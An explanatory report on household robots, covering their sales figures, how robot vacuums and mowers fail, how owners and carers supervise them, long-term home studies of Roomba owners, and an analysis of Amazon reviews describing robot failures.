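# How household robots fail and how their owners supervise them

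## What household robots do, and what counts as a failure

A household robot is a machine that moves by itself in or around a home to do chores, give care or keep company. Most clean floors. Others mow lawns, wash windows, talk to people who live alone, or lift a cup for someone who can't do so alone. In 2026 a few paying households also received humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like a person. All of these machines fail at times, and then someone has to notice and fix the problem. Who that is and what they can do depend a good deal on the machine.

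### The machines in homes today

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the broadest count of consumer robot sales. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 34.2 million consumer robots were sold in 2025. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports that robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer robot sales in 2024.

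Most household robots are vacuums, many of which also mop. The market-research firm IDC counted 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025, and nearly three-quarters of them, or roughly 24 million, were vacuums, according to its *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). Another 7.885 million vacuums shipped in the second quarter of 2026, the Chinese financial site 中金在线 reported in *IDC：26Q2全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). The revenue in that report works out to about $490 a machine before tax. Surveys in the United States have found similar rates of ownership. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* found that 15% of 1,070 adults owned a robot vacuum, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 13% said they had one that uses AI.

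Robot lawn mowers are far fewer but spreading fast. Older models stay inside a wire that the owner lays around the lawn. Newer ones need no wire and find their position from corrected satellite signals, cameras or lidar (a laser that measures distance). IDC counted 1.32 million wire-free mowers shipped in 2025, 66.2% of all mower shipments, which implies a total of about two million. In the second quarter of 2026, makers shipped 939,000 mowers, 84.2% of them wire-free. They also shipped 847,000 window cleaners and 1.533 million pool cleaners.

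Sales figures are sparser for robots that give care or company. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes socially assistive robots, which offer conversation, reminders and encouragement, from assistive robots such as robotic arms and smart wheelchairs, which help a disabled person move, wash or eat. IFR registered only 536 sales of care-at-home robots worldwide in 2024. That number is surely too low to cover every assistive device in homes, partly because of how the industry classifies its products. Under IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026), an arm that a person steers throughout is a "robotic device", not a robot, and one intended as medical electrical equipment counts as a medical robot. Companion robots are presumably among the 3% of consumer sales outside domestic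 tasks, which amount to about 600,000 machines of all kinds.

Sales figures exist for humanoid robots, but not for homes, so the number in homes is unknown. IFR put sales of full-size humanoids, those above 140 cm, at about 7,000 in 2025, all meant for commercial and professional use. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoids of all kinds shipped in the first nine months of 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) that parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

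### How a robot vacuum finds its way, and where it goes wrong

The vacuum is the most common household robot, so it is the best example of how failures arise. Its work has four steps.

The robot first builds a map. It drives along the walls and around the furniture while a spinning laser or a camera measures the surroundings and sensors in the wheels measure how far it has rolled. Software combines these measurements into a floor plan and, in the same calculation, estimates where the robot is on it. If somebody carries the robot to another room or moves the sofa, the measurements may stop matching the plan, and the robot then loses its position. Sometimes it starts a new map and loses the no-go zones the owner drew on the old one.

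The software then plans a route by splitting the floor plan into rooms and laying parallel lanes across each. If a door was closed during mapping, the route misses the whole room behind it. The robot can also leave the last room half done if its battery has aged faster than the software accounts for.

The map shows walls and wardrobes but not a sock dropped since it was made, so the robot also has to detect obstacles as it drives. A bumper registers contact, infrared sensors underneath detect stairs, and more expensive models add a forward camera with image recognition. A phone charger's cable can lie too low for any of these to detect and end up wound round the brush. The sensors can also detect hazards that aren't there. A black rug reflects so little infrared light that the stair sensor can register a drop, in which case the robot won't cross it.

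When the job ends or the battery runs low, the robot drives back to the dock's location on its map and lines itself up, often using an infrared signal. A chair in front of the dock is enough to stop it from docking. Dirty charging contacts can keep the battery from charging, and this failure is easy to miss because the robot looks normal on its dock.

### Failure from the user's side

With the black rug, every part of the robot worked as designed, but the rug is still dirty. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose definition one uses.

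Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures. They define a failure as a degraded ability that makes the robot's behaviour depart from what is ideal, normal or correct. They include behaviour that is merely unexpected, because people sometimes mistake an intended but puzzling action for an error. The simplest version of this definition for a household is that a failure is any event in which the robot does not do what its user expected, whether or not it did what it was built to do.

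The drawback of this definition is that expectations differ, so the same robot behaving the same way can fail in one home and not next door, and a buyer with unrealistic expectations will record many failures. But a stricter definition would require knowledge that owners don't have. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which even trained roboticists often could not connect a symptom with its cause. *Helping or watching it happen*, an experiment on robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that ordinary users must often infer the cause from what the robot visibly does.

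Engineers describe the hidden causes of a failure as a chain in which a fault puts the system into an error, and the error may produce a failure. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example. Too much light in the camera image (the fault) can make the software miss a white glue bottle (the error), and the bottle is then absent from the robot's record of the objects in front of it (the failure). Low sun through a patio door could similarly cause a robot vacuum to miss a sock, and the owner would see only that the sock had been chewed.

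### Technical failures, interaction failures, and three kinds of error

Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into technical and interaction failures. A technical failure comes from the hardware or software, as when a wheel motor burns out or a message from the app never reaches the robot. They attribute interaction failures to uncertainty in how the robot deals with its surroundings, other machines and people, and they count human errors and breaches of social norms among these failures. In everyday use, "interaction failure" usually means only a failure in the exchange between person and robot. For example, the owner says "clean the kitchen" over the noise of the extractor fan and nothing happens, or a companion robot starts chatting in the middle of a phone call.

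Technical failures can be hard to distinguish from human error. When hair stops a brush, the failure looks technical, but the cause may be an owner who hasn't cleaned the brush for months. As of 2018, almost all the errors in the reviewed studies were technical, only a few studies looked at social norms, and none focused on human error, which must cause a fair share of the problems in homes.

A second classification comes from the psychologist James Reason's work on human error. A slip is a right plan carried out wrongly, a lapse is a forgotten step, and a mistake is a wrong plan. Honig and Oron-Gilad apply these terms to people's errors. An owner who taps "bedroom" when she meant "bathroom" has made a slip, and one who forgets to fill the water tank has had a lapse. An owner who sends a wet mop over unsealed wood, believing the floor can take it, has made a mistake. Honig and Oron-Gilad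 also include deliberate violations, such as driving the robot into a wall.

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, an online experiment on how people judge a failing robot arm, apply the same three words to the machine. Carried over to chores:

- Slip: an arm reaches for the right cup, closes its gripper too early and knocks the cup over.
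- Lapse: a mopping robot goes back to rinse its pad halfway through the kitchen and never returns to finish.
- Mistake: a humanoid with instructions to put the toys away puts the television remote in the toy box.

The borrowed terms need care, since a robot that stops may be waiting for a reply from a server and has not "forgotten" anything in the human sense. Violette and colleagues count any long stretch without progress towards the goal as a lapse, which an onlooker can at least see.

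Neither classification measures how severe a failure is. To measure severity, Honig and Oron-Gilad rate each failure twice, once for its effect on the robot's functioning and once for its effect on people's willingness to keep using it. The two ratings can differ widely. A vacuum that spreads a dog's mess across a carpet may still work perfectly, but its owner may never use it again.

### Who supervises, and what they can see and stop

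Supervision means preparing for the robot, watching it, stopping it, correcting it and deciding what it may do. Five sorts of people do this, with very different views of the same machine. What each can do varies by product, but in outline:

| Supervisor | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in the room | The robot and everything around it | Anything, by pressing the button, lifting the robot or clearing its path |
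| Owner using an app | A map, status messages, on some models a camera picture | The current job; cannot untangle a brush |
| User who operates the robot directly, for instance an arm with a joystick | The arm and its target, from a chair or bed | Each movement as it happens; may be unable to pick up what the arm drops |
| Carer or researcher at a distance | A video link, sensor alerts, or logs read afterwards | Movement, if there is a live control link; otherwise only by phoning someone in the home |
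| Company's remote operator | What the robot's cameras show | The robot's movements, while the connection holds |

An owner in the same room is best placed to supervise a household robot, but the robot was supposed to free that person to do something else. Much of the work of supervising a robot vacuum therefore comes before the run, when somebody picks up the cables, or after it.

In care settings, the person who supervises the robot is often not the person it serves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare residential care homes, where trained staff can reset or move a device, with private homes, where nobody is formally on duty and there can be long gaps between visits from family and carers. In private homes, relatives often set up and troubleshoot the robot, and technical help comes from remote support, from whoever is available, or not at all. Carers and clinicians can remotely steer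 some robots, most of which are video-call screens on wheels.

Some humanoid services include a remote operator from the company, who may control the robot's movements (teleoperation), often through a virtual-reality headset. IFR notes that most current humanoid applications remain specialised and often need teleoperation.

If the connection drops, a person supervising remotely can no longer see the robot or tell it to stop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep running locally when this happens and that the system clearly show which services are down. Stopping is nearly always safe for a floor cleaner, but it may not be for an arm holding a hot drink over somebody's lap.

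Supervision also changes what anyone can count. If a remote operator steers round the sock, the owner sees a robot that copes with socks.

### Why failure counts cannot be added together

If a robot vacuum catches on the same phone cable every other day, its log will record about 180 errors a year. The owner may write one negative review, or none. An injury register would contain no record of the problem, and the robot would get a perfect score in a laboratory trial on a floor without cables. If the owner learns to unplug the cable before each run, the errors will stop appearing in the log, though a researcher who visits the home might notice the new habit. Each of these records can be accurate, but they measure different things, so adding them together would be meaningless.

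A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure such as hours of use, robots in service, or attempts at a task. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite a mean time between failures of often no more than a few hours for robots in field environments, which is a proper rate but not one for home vacuums. Most evidence about household robots lacks a denominator.

Customer reviews don't record how many hours the robots ran, so fifty complaints about a jammed brush could come from ten thousand hours of cleaning or ten million. Owners who wrote no review may be happy with the robot or may have stopped using it. Incident reports leave out how many robots are in use. Suppose one maker has 30 reports of overheating batteries and another has 10. If the first has three million machines in homes and the second has 200,000, the second maker's robots overheat five times as often, though the report counts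 alone make the first maker look three times worse.

Trials report a task success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. But the testers choose the task and the objects, and decide when the task is complete. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten attempts at folding towels on a clear table may not succeed as often with the laundry of a family of five.

Sales figures are too inconsistent to fill the gap reliably. IFR's two reports give 20.1 million consumer robots for 2024 and 34.2 million for 2025, a rise of 70%, but IFR reports growth of 37%. This is probably because the sample of suppliers changes each year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one report with another. IDC's mower counts are also inconsistent. Yicai Global's *China’s Cleaning Robot Makers Make Clean Sweep of Global Top Four Firms* cited an IDC figure of 2.3 million mowers for a half-year,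 apparently the first half of 2025, which is more than IDC's later figures imply for that whole year.

A shipped robot is also not necessarily in anyone's home. European vacuum shipments rose 64% in the second quarter of 2026, and according to 中金在线's report of the IDC data, leading brands stocked local warehouses in bulk for the spring sales. Other robots are broken, resold or sitting unused. The makers could probably supply much of the missing data, since a robot with an app can report every run and every error. Until they publish it, comparisons are safer within one source, where the same people counted the robots in the same way.

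## What long visits to robot owners' homes found

Owners soon stop noticing the work they do for a robot vacuum. After two months with hers, a woman in Atlanta said she kept track of her use of it no more than her use of her refrigerator or microwave. She would have had little to write on a questionnaire, but a researcher who visits repeatedly can see what has moved in the house.

### The studies and the households

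The largest of these field studies took place in and around Atlanta in 2007 and 2008. Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave a Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped vacuum, to 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance, as they describe in *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010). They visited each home five times: a week before the robot came, the day it came, and two weeks, two months and six months later, though one household dropped out after the fourth visit. The 48 adults rated the robot on seven-point scales, ticked off what they had done with it, and marked on a plan of the home where they had run it. *Robots in the Wild* (2009), an earlier paper by Sung, Christensen and Grinter on the same households, reports that some methods failed. For example, the researchers had hoped people would keep a log with disposable cameras, but most forgot, so the team asked for emails instead.

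Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, repeated the design with nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, giving out Roombas and making five visits over six months. They also had people keep cleaning diaries, which recorded 634 tasks.

Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021), in *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, studied robot mowers as well as vacuums. They spoke to 27 people in 24 Danish households. They interviewed 12 of the households by phone or online and nine during a tour of the home. The other three borrowed a Roborock vacuum-and-mop for ten days and were the only households visited more than once. Most of the rest had owned robots for months or years, including one that had owned them for ten years.

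All three teams built on Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo's *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006), an American study of the Roomba. Schneiders and colleagues say it lasted four months, and Fink and colleagues count 14 households in Forlizzi's American work. Forlizzi and DiSalvo found that people vacuumed more with the robot, both planned and on impulse, and cleared obstacles out of its way. They also found that how a robot first came into a household affected who felt responsible for it, so the Atlanta researchers asked the whole family to be there for the unpacking.

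Forlizzi then ran the only one of these studies with a comparison, giving six families either a Roomba or a light upright vacuum. Experientia's short summary, *Ethnographic study of robotic products in the home*, reports that only the robot changed how the families cleaned. According to Schneiders and colleagues, two of the three Roomba families had got rid of their ordinary vacuum by the end of the study.

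### What owners do before, during and after a run

Owners clear the floor before running the robot. Atlanta households that still used the robot after six months had made a habit of folding up rugs and putting away wires. One Danish household went around the whole house every morning picking things up, and others stopped leaving things on the floor. Skipping this step could waste the run or cause damage. One Danish owner didn't check the lawn, and the robot mower destroyed a towel and then broke down.

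Some owners kept the robot out of places that were easier to close off than to clear. Atlanta families blocked its way with whatever was nearby, including toy cars. A Danish owner shut the bathroom door before every run because the robot could get in but not out. Some Roombas came with infrared beacons that act as an invisible wall, though a few of the Swiss participants had trouble using them.

Other changes were permanent. In Atlanta, one person put a book under a lamp so that the robot wouldn't get stuck trying to climb the base, and another cut the tassels off a rug. One family in the Lausanne study bought covers for the cables of their television and games console. Danish owners took out door thresholds, fitted new legs to a sofa so that the robot could get underneath, and designed special feet to protect a pair of speakers from scratches. One owner had the whole house designed with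 a robot in mind.

Owners changed their gardens even more. All 13 Danish households with a robot mower altered theirs at least a little. Some sank the trampoline into the ground or removed flower beds, and some put up fences to keep the mower from falling into a lake. One household replaced the grass in front of and beside the house with stones and tiles so it could get rid of its manual mower.

Owners also have to choose when to run the robot. Running it when everyone is out avoids the noise, but then nobody is there to help if it gets stuck. Most of the Swiss participants found the noise annoying, and some also disliked leaving the robot alone in the house. One couple in that study ran it downstairs at night, but it woke them upstairs. A Danish owner liked to start the vacuum by phone when leaving work, so that it would be finished when they got home. Another never ran it while out, worried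 that they had forgotten something on the children's floor. When the pandemic kept people at home, several Danish households ran their robots less often or found them more annoying.

At home, owners can tell what a robot is doing from its sounds. Most regular users in Atlanta could describe the sounds for starting, stopping and a low battery, while others didn't know the robot made any sounds. Sung and colleagues used this to check who was really using the robot. When away from home, Danish owners could check on their robots through apps and notifications. One had bought a cheap mower without any connection and pointed a smart camera at the lawn instead. Much of this watching had no particular purpose, even among people who had owned robots for years.

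When a robot gets stuck, someone has to free it and, ideally, work out why. A 40-year-old man in the Lausanne study, who lived alone, often came home in the first days to find his robot stuck. Each time he found the cause and fixed it, and after a week he considered the flat safe for the robot. But for six months he still put the coffee table on the sofa and moved the chairs before a run.

The last kind of work is upkeep, which includes emptying the bin, cleaning the brushes, changing filters and replacing worn parts. This work grew with time. In Atlanta, how people used their robots barely changed between the second and sixth months, but they reported more technical problems. Poor maintenance was often the cause, so some people kept the brush-cleaning tool next to their house keys as a reminder. A study that ended at two months would have missed much of the wear.

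### Chores removed and chores added

Before they bought a robot, Danish owners thought of vacuuming or mowing as a single task. Afterwards they saw it as setting up the home, preparing and maintaining, and the cleaning or mowing itself, and the robot does only the last of these.

All but one of the Danish households with a floor robot ran it more often than they had vacuumed by hand, in some cases daily instead of weekly. One home went from mopping monthly to mopping several times a week. More frequent runs mean that owners have to pick up socks and empty the bin more often.

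All 24 Danish households still considered this a good trade. About half said they no longer vacuumed by hand. One owner found cleaning out a clogged robot far more satisfying than vacuuming, because the robot visibly worked better afterwards. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that owners care more about the kind of work than the amount, which seems plausible for people who like machines but may not hold for others. Guri Verne's *Adapting to a Robot* (2020), a first-person account of living with a robot mower, describes a shift from gardening to jobs closer to engineering and electrical work. Schneiders and colleagues report Verne's warning that some people could reject a mower if those jobs demand too much of them.

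The Swiss results were less favourable. Six of the nine households did not find the robot useful, because the home seemed no cleaner or they saved no time. People also rarely ran it in the bathroom, the room they vacuumed most, because they feared a wet spot would damage it. The bathroom accounted for 35% of vacuuming by hand but only 2% of robot runs. A third of the runs with a recorded length took 15 minutes or less, because people tended to switch the robot off before it had finished.

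In the Swiss study, the ordinary vacuum's share of all cleaning tasks fell from 17% before the robot arrived to 8% after six months. This isn't clear evidence that the robot saved work, because people also used the robot less over time, and Fink and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study had prompted extra vacuuming at the start.

It is still unclear whether robot owners gain time overall. The Atlanta, Swiss and Danish papers don't report the total time a household spent cleaning, clearing and repairing before and after it got a robot. Coggins notes in *More work for Roomba?* that companies design these robots to relieve people of housework, which would seem to leave more time for private life.

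### From the first run to routine

The Atlanta researchers arranged their findings in a framework that they named Domestic Robot Ecology. It treats the robot together with everything around it: the space (rooms and furniture, but also the family's way of living), the "social actors" (users, people who only play with the robot or talk about it, and pets), and the tasks. Within these surroundings a robot can have five kinds of relationship:

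- It is a tool that does the chore.
- It changes the surroundings itself, for instance by removing pet hair or pushing small objects about.
- It gives people a reason to change the surroundings, such as moving wires.
- It affects how people deal with each other, as when a child takes over the vacuuming or guests gather to watch.
- People treat it socially, for instance by naming it or talking to it.

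The framework divides these relationships into four stages. In the pre-adoption stage, people form expectations of the robot. Expectations in Atlanta were high, with every household marking its entire indoor area as the place where the robot would run.

During adoption, the first encounter with the robot, people followed the Roomba around, put their feet in its way and checked how much dirt was in the bin. After this first run, the average rating for intelligence rose from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 7 and for emotional attachment from 3.9 to 4.4. Usefulness also rose, from 4.9 to 5.2, but by little enough that it could be chance.

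Adaptation lasted about a month. People ran the robot more than the floors needed and tried it on a porch and inside a van full of crumbs. During that month, the robot also broke a full-sized mirror and damaged furniture, and people made most of the changes to their homes.

In the last stage, use and retention, households went back to treating the robot as a cleaning tool, but used it for less than they had planned. One household that had marked all three floors for cleaning now ran it only in busy areas such as the kitchen and living room. Most households had ticked "watch it for fun" at two weeks, but hardly any did at six months. This temporary increase in use and interest during the first weeks is called the novelty effect. Sung and colleagues estimated that stable routines began at about two months, though one household barely used its Roomba for four months, then took it to a cottage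 and began using it regularly there.

The Swiss households fitted the framework well enough that Fink and colleagues dropped their plan to build their own. This fit is limited support for the framework, because almost any household that keeps a robot will pass through similar stages. Sung and colleagues took the four stages from earlier writing on how people adopt technology, and sorted their interviews into them before looking for patterns. The framework is less useful for households that don't keep their robot. It allows for rejection during adaptation, but one Atlanta household gave up after five months, when it should have been well into retention. Four of the nine Swiss households were still undecided when the study ended.

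### Households that stopped, and why

Fink and colleagues give the clearest count. After six months, three of the nine households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it now and then, and two (22%) had stopped using it completely. However, they count a 71-year-old woman as an occasional user but write elsewhere that she stopped completely after about three months. Including her raises the share of households that stopped to a third.

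Sung and colleagues don't report what share of the Atlanta households stopped using the robot. Their two papers appear to number the households the same way, and if so, at least three of the 30 stopped. One man gave up after a few runs because he had to pick things up first, which he had said beforehand he wouldn't do. Another household liked how well the robot cleaned but abandoned it after frequent technical failures. At two weeks, a third household had ticked ten of the eleven activities on the researchers' list, and two daughters, aged nine and twelve, had taken over running and maintaining the robot. At six months, the family ticked none of the activities, not even cleaning.

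The layout of the Swiss homes was a common obstacle. Door sills stopped the robot in two of them, and some sockets were too high or too far away for the charging station. The couple who had tried night runs also had door sills, as well as a toddler who was too interested in the robot, and they stopped. Another woman with door sills was quite content because they kept the robot in the kitchen, where she wanted it. One participant believed nobody could clean as well as she did, and wouldn't accept help from her husband or a cleaning service either.

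Difficulty in operating the robot was probably not the main reason people stopped using it. After six months, Swiss participants still rated its ease of use at 6.1 out of 7, while their rating of its usefulness had fallen from a peak of 5.2 to 4.2. Disappointment may have mattered more. Before they saw the robot, the people who later stopped using it gave it the highest average rating for overall impression (5.7), and the people who kept using it gave it the lowest (4.5). However, only 15 people gave usable ratings, and one household that stopped included a father with a background in robotics, whose expectations were more realistic than most.

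### Names, excuses and who looks after the robot

In Atlanta, 13 of the 30 households named their Roomba within two weeks. Nineteen talked to it and called it "he" or "she", and three bought it a costume. Only six new names appeared after the first two weeks, and some of those may have replaced old ones. By six months, only 12 households still talked to the robot.

The Swiss researchers saw far less of this. One woman named her robot "Elvis", mostly for fun, and nobody decorated one. With only nine households, the difference could be due to chance, and the two countries may also differ. Researchers can also influence whether people personalise their robots. In *Pimp My Roomba*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave 15 households a kit for customising the robot and found support for the idea that design choices can lead people to personalise it. In the six-month study, people had to rate their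 emotional attachment to the Roomba before they had unpacked it, which may have suggested the idea of attachment to some of them. However, the Swiss team also asked about attachment and still found only one named robot.

People made excuses for the robot, especially early on. Atlanta families forgave accidents in the first month because they mistakenly thought the robot was still learning about the home. A Roomba of that time could not make a map. Other people blamed themselves. One family that had run the robot only a couple of times in two months said they had judged it unfairly and should have used it more. In Switzerland, the 71-year-old woman felt so sorry for her robot as it bumped into a stack of old magazines that she finally cleared them away, after more than two years.

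The studies differ on who ends up running the robot. Forlizzi found that more of the family joined in the cleaning, and in three Atlanta households children became the main users. Fink and colleagues saw children help at first, but not for long. In the diaries from that study, women carried out 67% of the robot runs and men 23%, somewhat more than men's 14% share of vacuuming by hand. One mother explained that her husband didn't use the Roomba because he never vacuumed and she considered it a vacuum.

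In Denmark, one person was responsible for the robot in 17 of the 20 households with more than one member. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers interviewed only the person who claimed to be in charge in 21 of the 24 households. But the robots had also changed. Anyone in the room could press the button on an early Roomba, while the Danish robots ran largely from apps and voice assistants, which one person had often set up. In two homes, the partner at home with the robot would text or call the one who was out and ask them to start it.

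### Does attachment make owners tolerate failure?

Sung and colleagues report that people who still responded emotionally to their robot at six months were likely to put more effort into maintaining it. Affection may make people more patient, but it is equally possible that people grow fond of a robot that works, and that a well-maintained robot works better. They give no figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

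Fink and colleagues describe how the adults in each Swiss household behaved towards the robot, which allows a rough check. The attachment ratings are useless because the two interviewers explained the word "attachment" differently.

| Household | Adults' attachment | Use at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 40, alone | None reported | Regular |
| Couple, four children, dog | None reported | Regular |
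| Couple, three children, cat | None reported | Regular |
| Couple, two cats | Named it "Elvis" | Now and then |
| Woman, 71, dog | Talked to it, felt attached | Now and then, or stopped after three months |
| Couple, two daughters, cat | None reported | Now and then |
| Couple, two sons | None reported | Now and then, until they moved abroad |
| Couple, toddler | None reported | Stopped |
| Father, three sons | None reported | Stopped |

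Only two households showed any attachment to the robot, and neither was among the three that kept using it regularly. In one of the two, the 71-year-old woman phoned the researchers before a holiday because she worried that her robot would lack attention, and asked if she should lend it to a neighbour. She liked having to help it when it got tangled in the carpet, but she got little cleaning out of it.

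One Atlanta participant is a counterexample. The day after her robot was delivered, she emailed the researchers that she had renamed it from Andreas to Ricky, and she later sent them news articles about robots. When Ricky broke and the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself first, she accused them of handing out robots "preprogrammed to fail". She wrote that she was disabled and busy, and didn't know where the manual was. Her household appears to be the one that gave up after five months because of technical failures.

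The Danish owners put up with a lot of extra work, but Schneiders and colleagues don't mention any of them naming their robots or dressing them up. One owner was glad to have the robot but never wanted to see it. They all had a robot that did a chore they disliked, and its usefulness explains their patience well enough. This also fits the Swiss ratings, in which regular users gave the robot 6.1 out of 7 for usefulness, occasional users 4.6 and those who stopped using it 3.9. Attachment may have more to do with whether people keep a robot than whether they run it, but even that is doubtful. All four households of occasional users wanted to keep their robots, which had been free, and only two had shown any affection for them.

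### What better maps and cameras may have changed

Newer robots don't need some of the work described in these studies. Atlanta owners ran the Roomba in one room at a time and moved it between runs because it could not map the home. A robot with a map can clean several rooms in one run. No-go zones drawn in an app replace many of the toy cars and closed doors. Many current docks also empty the dust bin, although owners still have to change the bag.

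In 2010, Sung and colleagues expected that people would alter their homes less once robots could map rooms and avoid obstacles. The Danish study partly tests this, since every household had at least one robot from 2017 or later, and some of the robots had cameras that recognise objects. Owners still cleared floors and removed thresholds. If anything, they altered their homes more than people in Atlanta had, perhaps because they had paid for their robots and wanted them to work.

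Cameras could reduce the need to clear the floor more than maps could, if they reliably recognise objects such as a dropped sock. But some people don't want a camera in the house, and one Danish household had turned down the model it preferred for that reason. In gardens, even a mower that works without a boundary wire needs a fence or some other way to stay out of a lake.

Better sensors are less likely to have changed owners' habits. The novelty of a clever robot also wears off, and someone still has to remember to clean the brush.

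### What small, volunteer samples can show

A single household, like that of the woman with Ricky, is enough to show that a person can name a robot, like it and abandon it within six months. Repeated visits also show the order of events, such as technical problems building up after the routine has settled. Work that owners did in Atlanta, Lausanne and Denmark, such as clearing the floor, is probably common.

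Small samples are much worse for estimating rates. Fink and colleagues didn't pick their nine households at random, and they deliberately left out people with no interest in having a robot. Even in a random sample of nine, finding two households that stopped using the robot would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 60%. In the Atlanta study, nearly all the adults had been to college and about half the households earned more than $100,000 a year. In the Danish study, 22 of the 27 people interviewed were men.

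Participants got their robots free, so they may have tried less hard to make them work than someone who had paid several hundred dollars. On the other hand, regular visits from researchers can make people feel they ought to use the robot. Nobody in Atlanta reported such pressure when asked, but some participants felt guilty about not using the robot, and those who used it least tended to say they had used it but couldn't describe how. iRobot donated the Atlanta robots, and the acknowledgements in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* also thank the company for its support.

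The Danish sample has the opposite problem. Everyone in it except the three borrowers already had a robot, and the researchers found some of them through Facebook groups for robot owners. It is not surprising that they were all satisfied, since someone who gave up on a mower and sold it after a month would probably have left those groups.

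## What customer reviews and owner surveys report

Customer reviews and owner surveys cover thousands of robots, while home visits cover a few dozen households, too few to show which failures are common. However, nobody goes to the homes to check what the owners report in reviews and surveys.

### Ten thousand Amazon reviews

For *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* (2022), Honig, Bartal and colleagues downloaded about 15,000 reviews from Amazon between November 2018 and April 2020 and read 10,072 of them. Of these, 8,306 were about eight models of robot vacuum, 1,357 about four pool cleaners, 329 about a robot that scrubs barbecue grills, and 80 about lawn mowers. They chose models with many reviews, so the sample leans towards popular products.

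They defined failure as broadly as Honig and Oron-Gilad had, counting anything the customer thought was wrong. They marked a failure as a complaint if the customer was unhappy about it, and as a comment if the customer mentioned it in passing or wrote that it didn't matter much. Two people then independently assigned each failure to a category and a type, and a third settled any disagreements.

Two of the categories, technical and interaction failures, came from Honig and Oron-Gilad. The third, service failures, was new and covered problems with the company or the purchase, such as slow support, missing parts or a high price. A failure could go into more than one category, because reviews rarely reveal the cause. The types came from the reviews themselves, in which the researchers found 119 recurring failures and sorted them into 12 groups:

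| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Misses areas, gets stuck, doesn't return to the dock |
| Robustness and resilience | Stops working, loses parts |
| User effort | Hard to clean, needs too much watching |
| Incompatibility | Too loud, frightens pets, sets off the burglar alarm |
| Design | Dust bin too small, app lacks a function |
| Task completion method | Moves at random, keeps going over the same spot |
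| Market value | Not worth the price |
| Safety | Runs into furniture, swallows objects, falls downstairs |
| Charging and battery | Drains quickly, won't charge |
| User confusion | Unclear lights or instructions |
| Service quality | Poor support, used or damaged goods |
| Connection and updates | Loses Wi-Fi, won't connect to the app |

Here is an invented example. A buyer gives a robot vacuum two stars and writes: "It never finds its way back to the dock, so I have to hunt for it under the beds. After four months a wheel came off, and support took three weeks to answer. It's loud, but we run it when we're out." This review contains five failures:

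| Failure | Type | Category | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't return to the dock | Task completion | Technical | Complaint |
| Owner has to hunt for it | User effort | Interaction | Complaint |
| Wheel came off | Robustness and resilience | Technical | Complaint |
| Slow support | Service quality | Service | Complaint |
| Loud, but runs when they're out | Incompatibility | Interaction | Comment |

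The first two failures are a single event in the buyer's home, so the totals count grievances more than incidents.

In the real data, 4,549 reviews (45%) described at least one failure. Technical failures made up 49% of all failures and interaction failures about 30%. The most common types were task completion, robustness and resilience, and user effort, and the least common was charging and battery. Some of the reviewers counted in the 45% only disliked the price or the colour, which most people wouldn't call a robot failure. Only about a third of all reviews described a technical failure.

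Mowers did worst by far. Of the 80 mower reviews, 85% described a failure, compared with 43% of vacuum reviews. Mower reviews averaged 3.1 failures each, compared with 0.85 for vacuums. Mower owners also complained relatively more about the effort required. But 80 reviews of a handful of models are too few to judge robot mowers in general.

Some reviews describe one failure leading to another. Some owners taped over their vacuums' stair sensors so that the robots would cross dark carpets. The robots then cleaned the carpets, but some fell down the stairs. One mower lost a wheel, and the company was slow to send a technician because it had run short of wheels. The owner kept running it on three wheels until the blade hit the ground and broke.

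### Which failures cost stars

Nearly all one-star reviews (94%) described a failure, but so did 24% of five-star reviews. There were so many five-star reviews that more than half of the reviews describing a failure had four or five stars. Many buyers evidently consider some failures normal for a robot.

To find out which failures matter most, Honig and colleagues tried to predict each review's star rating from its complaints, leaving out the comments. They fitted several statistical models to 80% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. The best model, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees. It predicted the exact rating 73% of the time from the three categories and 70% from the twelve types.

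The model's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing five stars for every review would be right about 65% of the time. However, the model's errors were often small, such as predicting five stars for a four-star review.

Technical failures lowered ratings the most. Problems with robustness and resilience had the largest effect of any type, and the most common complaints about them were that the robot had stopped working or that parts had broken. Interaction failures were more common than service failures but lowered ratings less, and buyers more often dismissed them as minor. User effort in particular came up often but lowered ratings only slightly. Honig and colleagues suggest that buyers expected to put in some effort, or didn't mind as long as it was less work than doing the chore themselves, which fits what Danish owners said about their robots.

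Carames and colleagues studied 1,740 robot vacuum reviews, looking at situations where the owner had to troubleshoot. They classed 63% of these experiences as negative. Owners with positive experiences were willing to change their habits or their homes to solve the problem, even if the solution didn't work. More expensive robots drew more reviews about bad troubleshooting experiences, perhaps because their buyers expected more.

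Safety, connection problems and user confusion had the least effect on ratings. Buyers may still care about safety. A rare failure adds little to a model's ability to predict thousands of ratings, even if the robot gets the lowest rating whenever it happens.

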